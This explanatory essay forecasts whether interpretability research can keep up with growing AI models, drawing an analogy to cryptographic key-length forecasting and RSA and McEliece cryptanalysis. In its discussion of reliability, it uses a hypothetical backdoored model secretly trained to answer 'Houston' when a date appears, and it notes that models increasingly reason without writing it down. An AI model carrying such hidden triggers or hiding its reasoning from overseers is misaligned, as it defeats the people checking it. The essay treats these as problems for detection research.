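# Forecasting whether interpretability tools will keep pace with the growth of AI models

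## What it would mean for interpretability to keep pace

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, not only its outputs. This work requires processor time, researchers' hours and, increasingly, other AI models. The models under study keep growing, and so do researchers' budgets and tools. Forecasting whether interpretability will keep pace means estimating which will grow faster, the resources needed to explain a model to a required standard or the resources available for doing so.

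The question reached a wide audience in April 2025, when Dario Amodei wrote of a "race between interpretability and model intelligence" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Judging his claim requires some understanding of what there is to interpret inside a language model and how much of it current tools can recover.

### How a language model gets from Dallas to Austin

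A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses this prompt as its introductory example, and the discussion below uses it throughout.

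The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information between token positions. Attention has to carry what the model computed at "Dallas" to the final "is", because the next word depends on the numbers at that position. The rest of the layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, simple units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass on a result. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token it could output, and here "Austin" gets the highest.

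A model's parameters are the weights it uses in its calculations, and they stay fixed once training ends, whatever the prompt. Its activations are the numbers that the parameters produce on a particular prompt, so they change with every input. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which runs to many billions in large models, but interpretability researchers spend most of their time studying activations.

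Engineers choose the layout of the layers, the training text and the training procedure, but they don't write the parameters. The procedure starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly so that the correct next token becomes a little more probable. No programmer enters the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Amodei borrows a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the process to raising a plant on a trellis, where the gardener influences the rough shape but very little of the detail.

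Anyone who holds the parameters can print every number used to compute "Austin" and still not know why the model gave that answer. It might have worked out the state and then looked up its capital, or it might have memorised the ending of a very similar sentence in training, and the output would be the same.

### What the tools produce

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one thing in a model's activations. To look for Texas, they would record activations on a few thousand sentences about places inside and outside Texas, then fit a rule that separates the two groups. If the rule also classifies the Dallas prompt as being about Texas, the activations contain information about Texas. Probes take little compute to train, but they can only detect what researchers think to look for, and a positive result doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

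Researchers would prefer a list of everything the activations represent, without having to guess beforehand. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes it hard to get this list by reading neurons one by one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. To undo this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the subject model's activations as a handful of active entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is called a latent. Researchers hope that a latent matches a feature, meaning a direction or pattern in the activity that represents one concept. On the Dallas prompt, for example, they might find an active latent that is otherwise active on passages about Texas, and label it "Texas".

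Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that researchers can study neurons directly. A neuron can be active in a positive or negative direction, and each direction is called a pole. From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on where one sets the threshold for "one thing". If he is right, a large part of the work of interpretability may be avoidable.

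A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues traced these causal links with a method called circuit tracing. They first built a replacement model, an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku that uses 30 million learned features in place of the neurons and keeps the original's attention patterns. Wherever the copy's values differed from the original's, they added an error node, which makes up the difference but can't be interpreted. They then graphed the features active on the prompt and their influence on each other, removed the parts that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to strengthen those that promote the output "Austin". A shortcut runs alongside this two-step route, so both of the guesses above were partly right.

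The diagram describes the copy, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. In the most telling test, they turned down the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence would be unlikely to produce that result.

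This is about as good as an explanation of a language model gets, and it covers one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are drawn from those successes. Newer methods are lighter. The Jacobian lens, for example, uses a single linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) have since refined it in *Circuits Updates*. The lens is meant to reveal intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, such as "Texas", but it does not show how those steps are connected.

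### The race and its dates

Amodei's essay contains an estimate, a target and a bet, and readers often run them together.

Amodei writes that Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and that there may be "a billion or more concepts in even a small model". On those numbers, the company had found at most about 3% of what was there, and less if a medium-sized model holds more concepts than a small one. Amodei offers the billion only as a possibility and does not derive it. The 30 million is also uncertain, because it counts latents in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and a latent may not correspond to a real feature.

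Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but it attaches no probability to this goal. Amodei's own forecast is slower. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he compares to an MRI scan.

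He compares this with the arrival of AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought possible as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own dates, interpretability could mature several years after such systems arrive. He hoped that export controls on chips might give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability mature. Even the most favourable pairing of his dates leaves a gap of more than two years, which a lead of that size would not have closed. However, "as soon as" marks an early possibility, not a central forecast, and he adds that the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance improves the odds somewhat.

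The essay gives no figure for how fast the number of features grows with model size, or for how fast the cost of finding them falls. Its target is also hard to check, because it doesn't list the problems that "most model problems" would be measured against, define "reliably" with a number, or specify whether "by 2027" means the start or end of that year. Anthropic wrote in an update of October 19, 2026 that interpretability methods had become an important part of how it assesses the alignment of its models. This is real progress in using the methods, but it doesn't show what share of problems they catch.

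Amodei has since changed his mind about slowing AI progress. In 2025 he wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", and in a footnote he doubted that a slowdown was possible even among companies in democratic countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he called for companies to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up. One of his reasons is that AI now helps build its successors, which he says could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

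The image of a race is older than his essay. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge concluded that it "probably is" one. His argument is based on compression. People can absorb only so much information before an explanation stops helping them, which limits the size of a useful explanation but not the size of a model. As models grow, explanations of the same form therefore have to leave out more, and they describe the model's computation less faithfully. He adds that explanations take programmers' time and computing time, and that developers can put a model to use long before anyone can explain it.

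Sarkar thinks that if interpretability falls behind, it may matter less than it seems. He argues that people explain their conduct to each other well enough without access to neurons, and that most uses of AI are mundane ones where an unexplained model does no great harm. This is persuasive for a search box but much less so for a model that companies use for both trivial and dangerous work, and Sarkar himself expects general models to be used that way. His compression argument is also narrower than his title. It applies to explanations that a person must read and that aim to convey how the model reached a prediction. Whether a model has a particular flaw is a yes-or-no question, and the answer does not get longer as the model grows, though it may well get harder to find.

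### Four things that "keeping pace" can mean

Sarkar and Amodei are partly talking about different quantities, and there are at least four that a forecaster could track.

Building an interpretability tool for a given subject model and running it both take processor time. A probe for the concept of Texas takes almost none, but a dictionary with tens of millions of entries requires training a large second network on the subject model's activations.

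Interpretability also takes human labour. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that understanding the circuits its method found took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, while the reasoning of modern models runs to thousands of words. Two months later Anthropic (2025) released software that lets anyone generate graphs of such circuits for popular open models, but someone still had to read them. Labelling features is also slow. Sarkar calculated that checking the 14 million images in ImageNet, a standard research collection, at 30 seconds each would occupy fifty people for nearly 300 eight-hour days. At the same speed, those fifty people would need about 625 days for the 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and 57 years of working every day for a billion features. For this reason, Anthropic gave the labelling to an AI system. This practice, called automated interpretability,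 replaces much of the human labour with compute.

Another measure is the share of the model that the analysis covers. The 3% above and the quarter of prompts on which circuit tracing gave satisfying insight are both figures of this kind, but they have different denominators and should not be averaged. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a small number by hand.

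The last measure is reliability at finding flaws, meaning the proportion of hidden flaws that analysts find without being told what to look for, together with how often they raise false alarms. Suppose someone has secretly trained a model to answer "Houston" to the Dallas question whenever the prompt also contains a date. An analyst could perfectly explain how the model handles the ordinary prompt, including the Texas step, and learn nothing about the flaw, because the features that trigger it are inactive unless a date appears.

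A tool can do better on one of these while doing worse on another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a tool that turns an activation directly into ordinary English. One network writes the description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the researchers train the two together until the rebuilding works well. An analyst studying the Dallas prompt would read sentences instead of working through a graph, which ought to save hours. But both networks start as copies of the subject model, so the compute needed grows with the size of that model. The effect on reliability is harder to judge. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with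 independent methods.

Coverage and reliability can also change independently. In an invented example, a company's next model holds ten billion features where the last held one billion, and better engineering triples the dictionary from 30 million latents to 90 million at the same cost. The share of features covered still drops from 3% to 0.9%. Whether the analysts have become worse at catching the Houston flaw depends on whether its trigger is among the 90 million. A probe aimed at that trigger would catch the flaw while covering almost none of the model, provided someone had suspected it.

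The large research teams have been moving away from coverage as their goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand a network's mechanisms to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. A forecaster who tracked only coverage would count both shifts as a retreat, even if the new methods catch more flaws.

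Because these four quantities can move in different directions, a forecast has to hold one of them fixed, and that one should be reliability. An assurance level is a stated standard that an analysis must meet, such as a maximum rate of missed flaws of a given kind. For the Houston example, it might require finding at least 95 of every 100 hidden triggers of this type, with no more than one false alarm per 100 clean models. From here on, the quantity of interest is the combined compute and labour needed to meet a fixed assurance level as the subject model grows. Coverage then matters only as far as the standard requires it. Cryptographers do much the same when they define what counts as breaking a cipher and project the work an attacker would need. A developer who wants to argue in a safety case that a model is acceptably safe will need a standard of this kind.

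Fixing the level also avoids overstating progress. A tool that costs a tenth as much as its predecessor but misses twice as many triggers does not count as cheaper on this measure, because its cost must include the extra work needed to bring the misses back down to the standard. For some flaws, that may be impossible however much work is done.

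## How cryptographers project an attacker's capability

Whoever chooses the length of a cryptographic key has to guess how much computing power attackers will have years later. A hospital that encrypts its records today needs them to stay unreadable for decades to attackers who will have faster machines and may know better mathematics. Since the mid-1990s, cryptographers have published explicit rules for this choice, with growth rates that anyone can inspect and change. The rules are now old enough to check against what happened, and anyone applying them to interpretability should know where they held and where they failed.

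### Keys and exhaustive search

A cipher scrambles a message using a key, a string of bits that outsiders don't know. With a symmetric cipher, the sender and receiver share the same key. Someone who intercepts the message can always try keys one by one until readable text comes out, which cryptographers call exhaustive search. A key of k bits has 2^k possible values, and a search tries half of them on average, so each extra bit doubles the work and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compare the attacker to a burglar at a well-made combination lock, who can't hear or feel the mechanism and has to dial one combination after another.

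Cryptographers' usual benchmark is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric cipher that the US government published in 1977. Its 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and in 1997 a search spread over the Internet found a key in about four months. A system's security level, stated in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the work needed to break it. DES has a security level of 56 bits, equal to its key length, because nobody has published a general attack that takes less work than trying every key.

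In RSA, the first practical public-key system, a key's length in bits is much greater than its security level. An RSA user publishes a very large number, the product of two primes, and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published number, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. An attacker therefore tries to factor the number, and can do so much faster than by testing primes in turn. The fastest published method is the number field sieve, which John Pollard invented in 1988. In August 1999 a team factored a 512-bit RSA number with about a fiftieth of the computing that a DES search takes, though with much more memory. If testing primes were the best attack, a 112-bit RSA number would be about as strong as DES. This difference in attacks is why RSA keys are thousands of bits long and symmetric keys only one or two hundred.

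### Four inputs to a key size

Older key-size recommendations rarely stated their assumptions. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Lenstra and Verheul set out to derive key sizes mechanically from stated settings, so that readers who disagreed with a setting could change it and recalculate. Their four inputs are how long the information must stay protected, a security margin, the computing environment, and cryptanalysis (the study of how to break ciphers).

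Life span is how long the information must stay protected, and the user specifies it. A transfer of funds is sensitive only briefly, while a company's plans need a few years of secrecy and a medical record may need a lifetime. To protect a file for twenty years from 2026, a user needs a key long enough to resist the attackers of 2046, because an attacker can copy the encrypted file now and try to decrypt it later.

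A security margin is the gap between the work an attack needs and the work an attacker can probably do. Lenstra and Verheul express it as a year, the last one in which the user was willing to trust DES. Their default is 1982, since DES appeared in 1977 and was due for review every five years. They claim only that DES was good enough for commercial use in 1982, not that nobody could break it then. They reject the alternative of requiring a key to be, say, a million times harder to break than the largest key anyone has broken, because the factor is arbitrary and because they expect secret breaks to run ahead of published ones.

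The computing environment covers what attackers can buy. The default settings assume that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a common reading of Moore's law, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, roughly in line with growth in US national product. Lenstra and Verheul checked the 18-month figure against designs for machines that search for DES keys. They started from a 1980 estimate of $50 million for a machine that needs two days per key. Adjusted for a $1 million budget and 13 years of progress, that estimate implies about six hours per key. A detailed $1 million design that Michael Wiener published in 1993 needed 3.5 hours. However, a machine that engineers actually built in 1998 for $130,000 was about 24 times slower than the same extrapolation implies, an anomaly Lenstra and Verheul attribute to the machine's small scale.

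Of the inputs, the assumption about progress in cryptanalysis has the weakest support. For symmetric ciphers, the default is no progress, because users will drop a cipher once someone finds a shortcut. For RSA, the default is that better methods halve the work of breaking a given key every 18 months, on top of the gains from hardware. This extrapolates from 25 years in which better algorithms had helped attackers about as much as faster machines had. Lenstra and Verheul list fifteen improvements since the early 1970s. Their recommended key sizes barely change if they start from a 1988 or 1994 factoring instead of the 1999 one, which is decent evidence that the rate had been steady until 1999.

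### From the inputs to a number

The unit of work is the Mips Year, the computing that a DEC VAX 11/780, a machine of the late 1970s, performs in a year. By convention, an ordinary PC of 1999 performs 450 Mips Years in a year. Breaking DES takes half a million of them, or about four months on 3,500 such PCs. The work that should be out of attackers' reach in year y, the "infeasible number of Mips Years", is then

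IMY(y) = 5×10⁵ · 2^(12(y−s)/m) · 2^(t(y−s)/b)

with these symbols and defaults:

- 5×10⁵ is the number of Mips Years needed to break DES.
- y is the year until which the protection has to last.
- s is the year until which the user trusted DES (1982).
- m is the number of months in which computing power doubles (18).
- t is 1 if that doubling is per dollar, so that budgets matter as well, and 0 if attackers' total computing power doubles whatever the price (1).
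- b is the number of years in which budgets double (10).

For 2012, y−s is 30 years, enough time for 20 doublings of computing power and 3 of budgets. Multiplying 5×10⁵ by 2²³ (about 8.4 million) gives 4.2×10¹² Mips Years. For 2026, y−s is 44 years, enough for 29.3 doublings of computing power and 4.4 of budgets, which gives 7.1×10¹⁵ Mips Years. A 1999 PC would need 16 trillion years to do that much computation.

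DES had a 56-bit key, and attackers have gained 33.7 doublings since 1982. Adding the two gives 89.7, so a symmetric cipher that runs as fast as DES needs a 90-bit key in 2026.

RSA takes more work, because the number field sieve gets slower only gradually as the number grows. Its running time is roughly proportional to

L[n] = e^(1.9229 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where n is the number to factor and ln is the natural logarithm. The team that factored the 512-bit number in 1999 used less than 10⁴ Mips Years. The recommended size for year y is the smallest k for which

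L[2^k] / L[2^512] ≥ IMY(y) · 2^(12(y−1999)/r) / 10⁴

The left side is how many times harder a k-bit number is to factor than a 512-bit one. The right side is how much more the attackers of year y can do than the team of 1999 did. Better algorithms halve the work every r months, with r set to 18. That gives 18 halvings between 1999 and 2026, which cut the work by a factor of about 260,000. After including the growth in machines and budgets, a key for 2026 has to be 1.9×10¹⁷ times harder to break than the 512-bit one, so it needs 2,236 bits.

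### Other rules, and where they disagree

A few years later Lenstra, in *Key Lengths* (2004), restated the margin in money. He multiplies the price of the equipment by the days it runs, so the 1980 machine, at $50 million for two days, comes to 100 million dollardays. Two more years of falling prices bring that down to about 40 million by 1982, and he calls a system adequate until a given year if breaking it in that year would cost about 40 million dollardays. A $40 million machine that needs one day and a $400,000 machine that needs a hundred days count as the same. Because the cost of any fixed attack halves every 18 months, a system has to gain a bit in that time just to stay where it was:

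λ(y) = 56 + 2(y − 1982)/3

Here λ(y) is the security level that is adequate until year y. For 2026 it is 56 + 29.3, or about 85 bits. The earlier rule gave 90 because it included the growth of budgets, which this formula leaves out. Lenstra warns that only the approximate values matter, and that using the formula beyond 2050 would "stretch the imagination".

Blaze and six other cryptographers and computer scientists had recommended longer keys in 1996, when US policy generally limited mass-market software for export to 40-bit keys. They estimated how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a 56-bit DES key. Someone with $10,000 worth of off-the-shelf programmable chips would need a year and a half, a company with $300,000 of custom chips would need three hours, and an intelligence agency with $300 million would need 12 seconds. A 75-bit key multiplies these times by 2¹⁹,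 about half a million, so the agency would need about 70 days. The group recommended moving to at least 75 bits immediately, and to 90 bits for data that had to stay secure for 20 years, since Moore's law adds about 14 bits to the key length needed over that period.

For the same two dates, 1996 and 2016, Lenstra and Verheul's defaults give 67 and 83 bits. The two rules assume nearly the same rate of improvement in attackers, but their results differ by seven or eight bits, a factor of 130 to 250, because they are meant for different attackers.

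The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a coarser scheme, which groups algorithms into a few security strengths and limits how long some of them may be used. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) summarises the May 2020 version. Algorithms with 80-bit strength, such as 1,024-bit RSA, may only process data that they already protect. Those with 112-bit strength, such as 2,048-bit RSA, are acceptable until 2030. Strengths of 128 bits or more, which require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, have no end date.

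By the formula in Lenstra's chapter, 88 bits are enough for 2030, so NIST will retire 112-bit symmetric ciphers with 24 bits to spare. For RSA, however, NIST accepts 2,048 bits until 2030, while Lenstra and Verheul recommend 2,493 for that year. This difference depends almost entirely on r, which describes how much mathematicians will improve the algorithms. With no allowance for such improvement, Lenstra and Verheul's inequality gives only about 1,640 bits for 2030, which makes NIST's figure look more than sufficient. Two careful sources can therefore disagree about whether a very common key size is safe because of this one parameter.

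Lenstra writes that Moore's law may be partly self-fulfilling because it influences the steady stream of improvements needed to sustain it, and that nothing comparable governs cryptanalysis. He assumes cryptanalysis will keep progressing at its past rate because he sees no reason to expect big changes in the community of researchers who study it.

### Public factoring records

The longest-running public test of these projections is the record for the largest RSA number openly factored. The record rose from 512 bits in 1999 to 829 bits in 2020. It then rose twice within 16 days in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's coding agent, Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The AI agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors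 and ran it on idle machines.

Lenstra and Verheul give two RSA key sizes for each year. Breaking the larger key takes as much computing as breaking a symmetric key recommended for that year, while breaking the smaller one costs as much money. For the smaller size, they assume that factoring needs ordinary PCs, which they estimate are about 2,600 times more expensive per unit of work than chips built to search keys. They advise taking this figure "with a large grain of salt".

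| Year | Recommended, equal computing | Recommended, equal cost | Public record | Work to break the larger size, relative to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 952 bits | 704 bits | 512 bits (set in 1999) | about 1 million times |
| 2020 | 1,881 bits | 1,472 bits | 829 bits | about 13 billion times |
| 2026 | 2,236 bits | 1,792 bits | 896 bits | about 750 billion times |

The last column applies L[n] to the sizes in the table. It somewhat overstates the ratios because the formula's estimates are too high when extrapolated this far.

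Nobody has publicly broken a key close to a recommended size, and the gap has widened. The default settings assume that attackers' capability doubles almost 39 times between 1999 and 2026, with 21 doublings from machines and budgets and 18 from algorithms. The public records advanced by about 18 doublings over the same period. The burst of September 2026, which took the record from 829 to 896 bits, required fewer than three doublings, while the defaults had allowed for more than eight since 2020.

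The recommended key sizes need a margin over the factoring records, because a record shows only what one team managed with the machines it could get. The factoring of 1999 took at most 20 PC-years, or a single day on 7,500 PCs, and a determined attacker would use far more computing than that. Attackers also have no reason to publish, and Lenstra and Verheul think it safe to assume that unpublished work is many years ahead. They tell a story that after Wiener presented his $1 million design at a conference, someone offered him a similar machine that cost 85% as much and was already five years old. A key must also stay safe for as long as the secret has to last, which may be twenty years after encryption. Lenstra and Verheul therefore deliberately underestimate the cost of attacks and offer their sizes as lower bounds.

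The history of 1,024-bit RSA shows how much time such a margin can give. The larger recommended size passed 1,024 bits in 2002. A 1,024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor than an 896-bit one by the running-time formula, and Weis said after his record that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre processors. Someone who followed the table would have stopped using 1,024-bit keys after 2001, about 25 years before so many organisations could decrypt their old messages.

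### When the mathematics gives way

The extrapolation assumes that attacks improve at a predictable rate, and Lenstra and Verheul warn that "a single bright idea" could ruin it. Such surprises had happened before. In the 1980s a new type of attack suddenly broke the knapsack systems, a popular family of public-key ciphers. Later, three independent groups showed how to break systems that used one special class of elliptic curves. For elliptic-curve systems in general, a younger alternative to RSA, the table gives a 2026 key size of 170 bits if nobody finds a better attack and 205 bits if attacks improve at the rate assumed for RSA. Lenstra and Verheul included the larger figure even though they suspected that any new insight might break the whole family, in which case neither key size would be secure.

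A newer case comes from the search for encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer factor numbers efficiently, which would break RSA. No such machine exists yet, but NIST has been evaluating replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. One candidate was SIKE, whose security rested on mathematical functions called isogenies. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) recounts that SIKE had already passed NIST's initial tests when, in 2022, researchers found an attack that took an hour on a standard PC. No one could have predicted this attack from the price of chips.

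The security of McEliece is taking longer to judge. It is the oldest post-quantum system, based on error-correcting codes, and had withstood attack for nearly 50 years. The standards body ISO adopted a modern version, Classic McEliece, in June 2026. That same month, Hemmert (2026), in *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing*, improved on all earlier methods of finding the secret key, but the attack still needed far more computation than the system's intended security level requires. Rumours of a break were also circulating. Classic McEliece (2026), the system's design team, noted that the first abstract of another paper included the claim that its attack "breaks the scheme", and that the wording changed a few days later.

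The important step came on August 7, when Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026) described, in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, an algorithm that distinguishes a McEliece public key from random data. For a code of length n, it runs in time n^(O(log n)), which grows far more slowly than the exponential time of exhaustive search. The algorithm doesn't by itself reveal the secret key, and *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), a news page of PostQuantum.com, pointed out that Classic McEliece had never come with a guarantee that its keys look random.

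Thirteen days later Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, turned the algorithm into a key-recovery attack. In its current revision the attack needs between 2⁹⁰ and 2¹⁰¹ bit operations, depending on the version of Classic McEliece. It relies on heuristic assumptions, which Vedenev tested on small codes. The attack solved three public McEliece challenges, two of them for the first time. Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, objected that the first version treated certain equations as independent when experiments showed they were not. Vedenev has since changed the method and says the objection no longer applies.

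Nobody can easily carry out 2⁹⁰ operations, and the estimate ignores the time spent on memory access, which could make the attack much slower in practice. The loss is still severe. The lowest strength for which NIST sets no end date is 128 bits, and testing a single key takes many bit operations, so the shortfall measured in the same units is larger than the apparent 27 to 38 bits. *Classic McEliece* (Ivezic, 2026) reported in October that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) now advises against new deployments, even though no practical attack exists. The speed of the loss matters as much as its size. Hemmert's paper and Vedenev's are less than eight weeks apart, and at the rate Lenstra and Verheul assumed for RSA, attackers would have gained about a tenth of a bit in that time.

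There is also reason to doubt that cryptanalysis will keep to its historical rate. AI Frontiers estimates that only a few thousand people are active in the field, based on the roughly 2,300 papers posted to its main archive in 2025, and argues that AI systems could add far more labour than that. It also reports that the researchers behind the August attack on McEliece acknowledged AI assistance in their proof, though it doesn't say which of the papers it means. In 2004, Lenstra could reasonably assume that the research community would stay much as it was, but that assumption is no longer reasonable.

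On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which the internet relies. The flaws lie in the mathematics of those methods. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies are withholding their methods, and that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance at the same time, but did not say in it that those systems are broken. Outsiders can't yet tell how the disclosure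 affects the comparison with factoring records, but it supports the old warning that published attacks are a poor guide to what is possible.

### What a margin can absorb

Cryptographers measure a safety margin in bits, so it can absorb any error that can also be expressed in bits. An attacker with a thousand times the expected budget uses up ten bits, and an algorithm that runs eight times faster uses up three. An error in the growth rate is harder to handle because it compounds, but it compounds slowly. If computing power doubled every 12 months instead of every 18, attackers would gain about seven extra bits over twenty years, and users could notice this and lengthen their keys.

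A forecast can also be wrong about how an attack's running time grows with key length, which is a different kind of error. Suppose someone finds an attack on k-bit keys that takes k³ steps instead of 2^k. Breaking a 128-bit key then takes about two million steps, which is trivial for a computer, and doubling the key's length makes the attacker's work only eight times harder. No practical key length restores the protection, so users have to replace the system. Knapsack systems and SIKE failed in roughly this way. In the intermediate case of McEliece, longer keys would still slow an attack whose running time grows as n^(O(log n)), but each added bit of security would require a much larger increase in key size than the designers had planned for.

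Attackers can also bypass the cipher, which makes its margin irrelevant. In the experience of Lenstra and Verheul, nearly all failures came from faulty protocols or passwords rather than from short keys. They describe networks that accepted 14-character passwords but encrypted each seven-character half separately, so an attacker could work on one half at a time.

Symmetric ciphers are the easiest to replace because many equivalent ones exist. Lenstra observes that public-key systems have few alternatives, so longer keys may be the only quick remedy even when they are a poor one. In its December 2026 guidance, the NSA combines both responses by directing organisations to the post-quantum standards and suggesting larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems they can't upgrade yet.

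### How early replacement has to start

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, put the timing of a replacement into a simple inequality. An organisation is in trouble if

required protection time + migration time > time until the attack

The two terms on the left are added because an organisation keeps using the old system until its migration ends, and the last message sent on it must then stay secret for its full term. Meanwhile, attackers can store intercepted messages and decrypt them later. Matishak and Martin quote the NSA as saying that adversaries are already doing so.

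Suppose a clinic must keep each file confidential for ten years and starts migrating to post-quantum methods at the end of 2026. US federal agencies have until 2030 to move the key exchange of their most important systems to these methods, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 for everything else. If the clinic meets the earliest of these dates, its migration takes four years. The BSI wrote in November 2024 that leading experts thought quantum computers might break RSA and elliptic-curve systems in the 2030s, so this example assumes an attack in 2035, nine years away. The ten years of confidentiality plus the four years of migration exceed those nine years by five, so five years' worth of files would become readable too soon. One of those years, 2026, has already passed, and files sent during it would be exposed even if the clinic migrated immediately.

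AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into use. If migration takes ten years, the clinic's shortfall grows from five years to eleven.

The time until the attack is the hardest of the three terms to estimate. For gradual erosion, a formula like IMY(y) can estimate it with an error of some years. No such formula exists for a new mathematical idea, and in June 2026 McEliece's users would have estimated decades. Law or circumstance usually determines how long the data must stay secret, which leaves migration time as the term to shorten. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their own discovery by bringing the migration of their systems forward from several years out to the first half of 2027.

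## Applying the cryptographic method to interpretability

Lenstra and Verheul calculate a key length from a starting amount of work and a few growth rates. The same arithmetic can compare the work of explaining a model with the resources available for it. Much like a code-breaker, an analyst examining a model faces work that grows with the size of the target but can do more of it each year. No published forecast appears to apply the method this way, so the forecasting model below is an illustration and its symbols are not standard.

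### The interpretability margin

Let N be the number of parameters in the subject model. Let W be the work needed to bring an analysis of it up to a fixed assurance level, such as finding at least 95 of every 100 hidden triggers like the Houston one. If the work grows as a power of the model's size, then

W = W₀ · (N/N₀)^α

where W₀ is the work that a reference model with N₀ parameters requires, and α is the scaling exponent. When a model grows tenfold, the work grows tenfold if α is 1 and a hundredfold if α is 2.

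The capacity C is the amount of this work that analysts can do in a year:

C = B · H · E · A

- B is the yearly budget for interpretability.
- H is hardware price-performance, the amount of computing that a dollar buys.
- E is method efficiency, the factor by which better methods reduce the work at the same assurance level.
- A is automation, the factor by which analysts get more done because AI systems take over their labour.

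The interpretability margin, in bits, compares the two:

M = log₂(C / W)

At zero bits, analysts have exactly the capacity they need. At 3 bits they have eight times as much, and at −1 they have half. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the yearly change in the margin is

ΔM = g_B + g_H + g_E + g_A − α · g_N

where each g is the growth rate of the quantity in its subscript, in doublings per year.

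Suppose a company starts with a margin of 3 bits. Its budget, hardware, methods and automation each double every two years, so its capacity doubles twice a year, and its models double in size every year. If α is 1, the margin grows by one bit a year and reaches 6 bits after three years. If α is 2, the margin stays at 3 bits. If α is 3, the margin shrinks by one bit a year and reaches zero after three years. The break-even exponent is the growth rate of capacity divided by the growth rate of model size, which is 2 here.

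An error in W₀ shifts the forecast margin by a fixed amount, while the effect of an error in α grows every year. If the company underestimated W₀ by a factor of eight, its true margin was zero from the start. If it took α to be 2 when the true value is 3, it loses one more bit of margin each year than it expected. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it on α.

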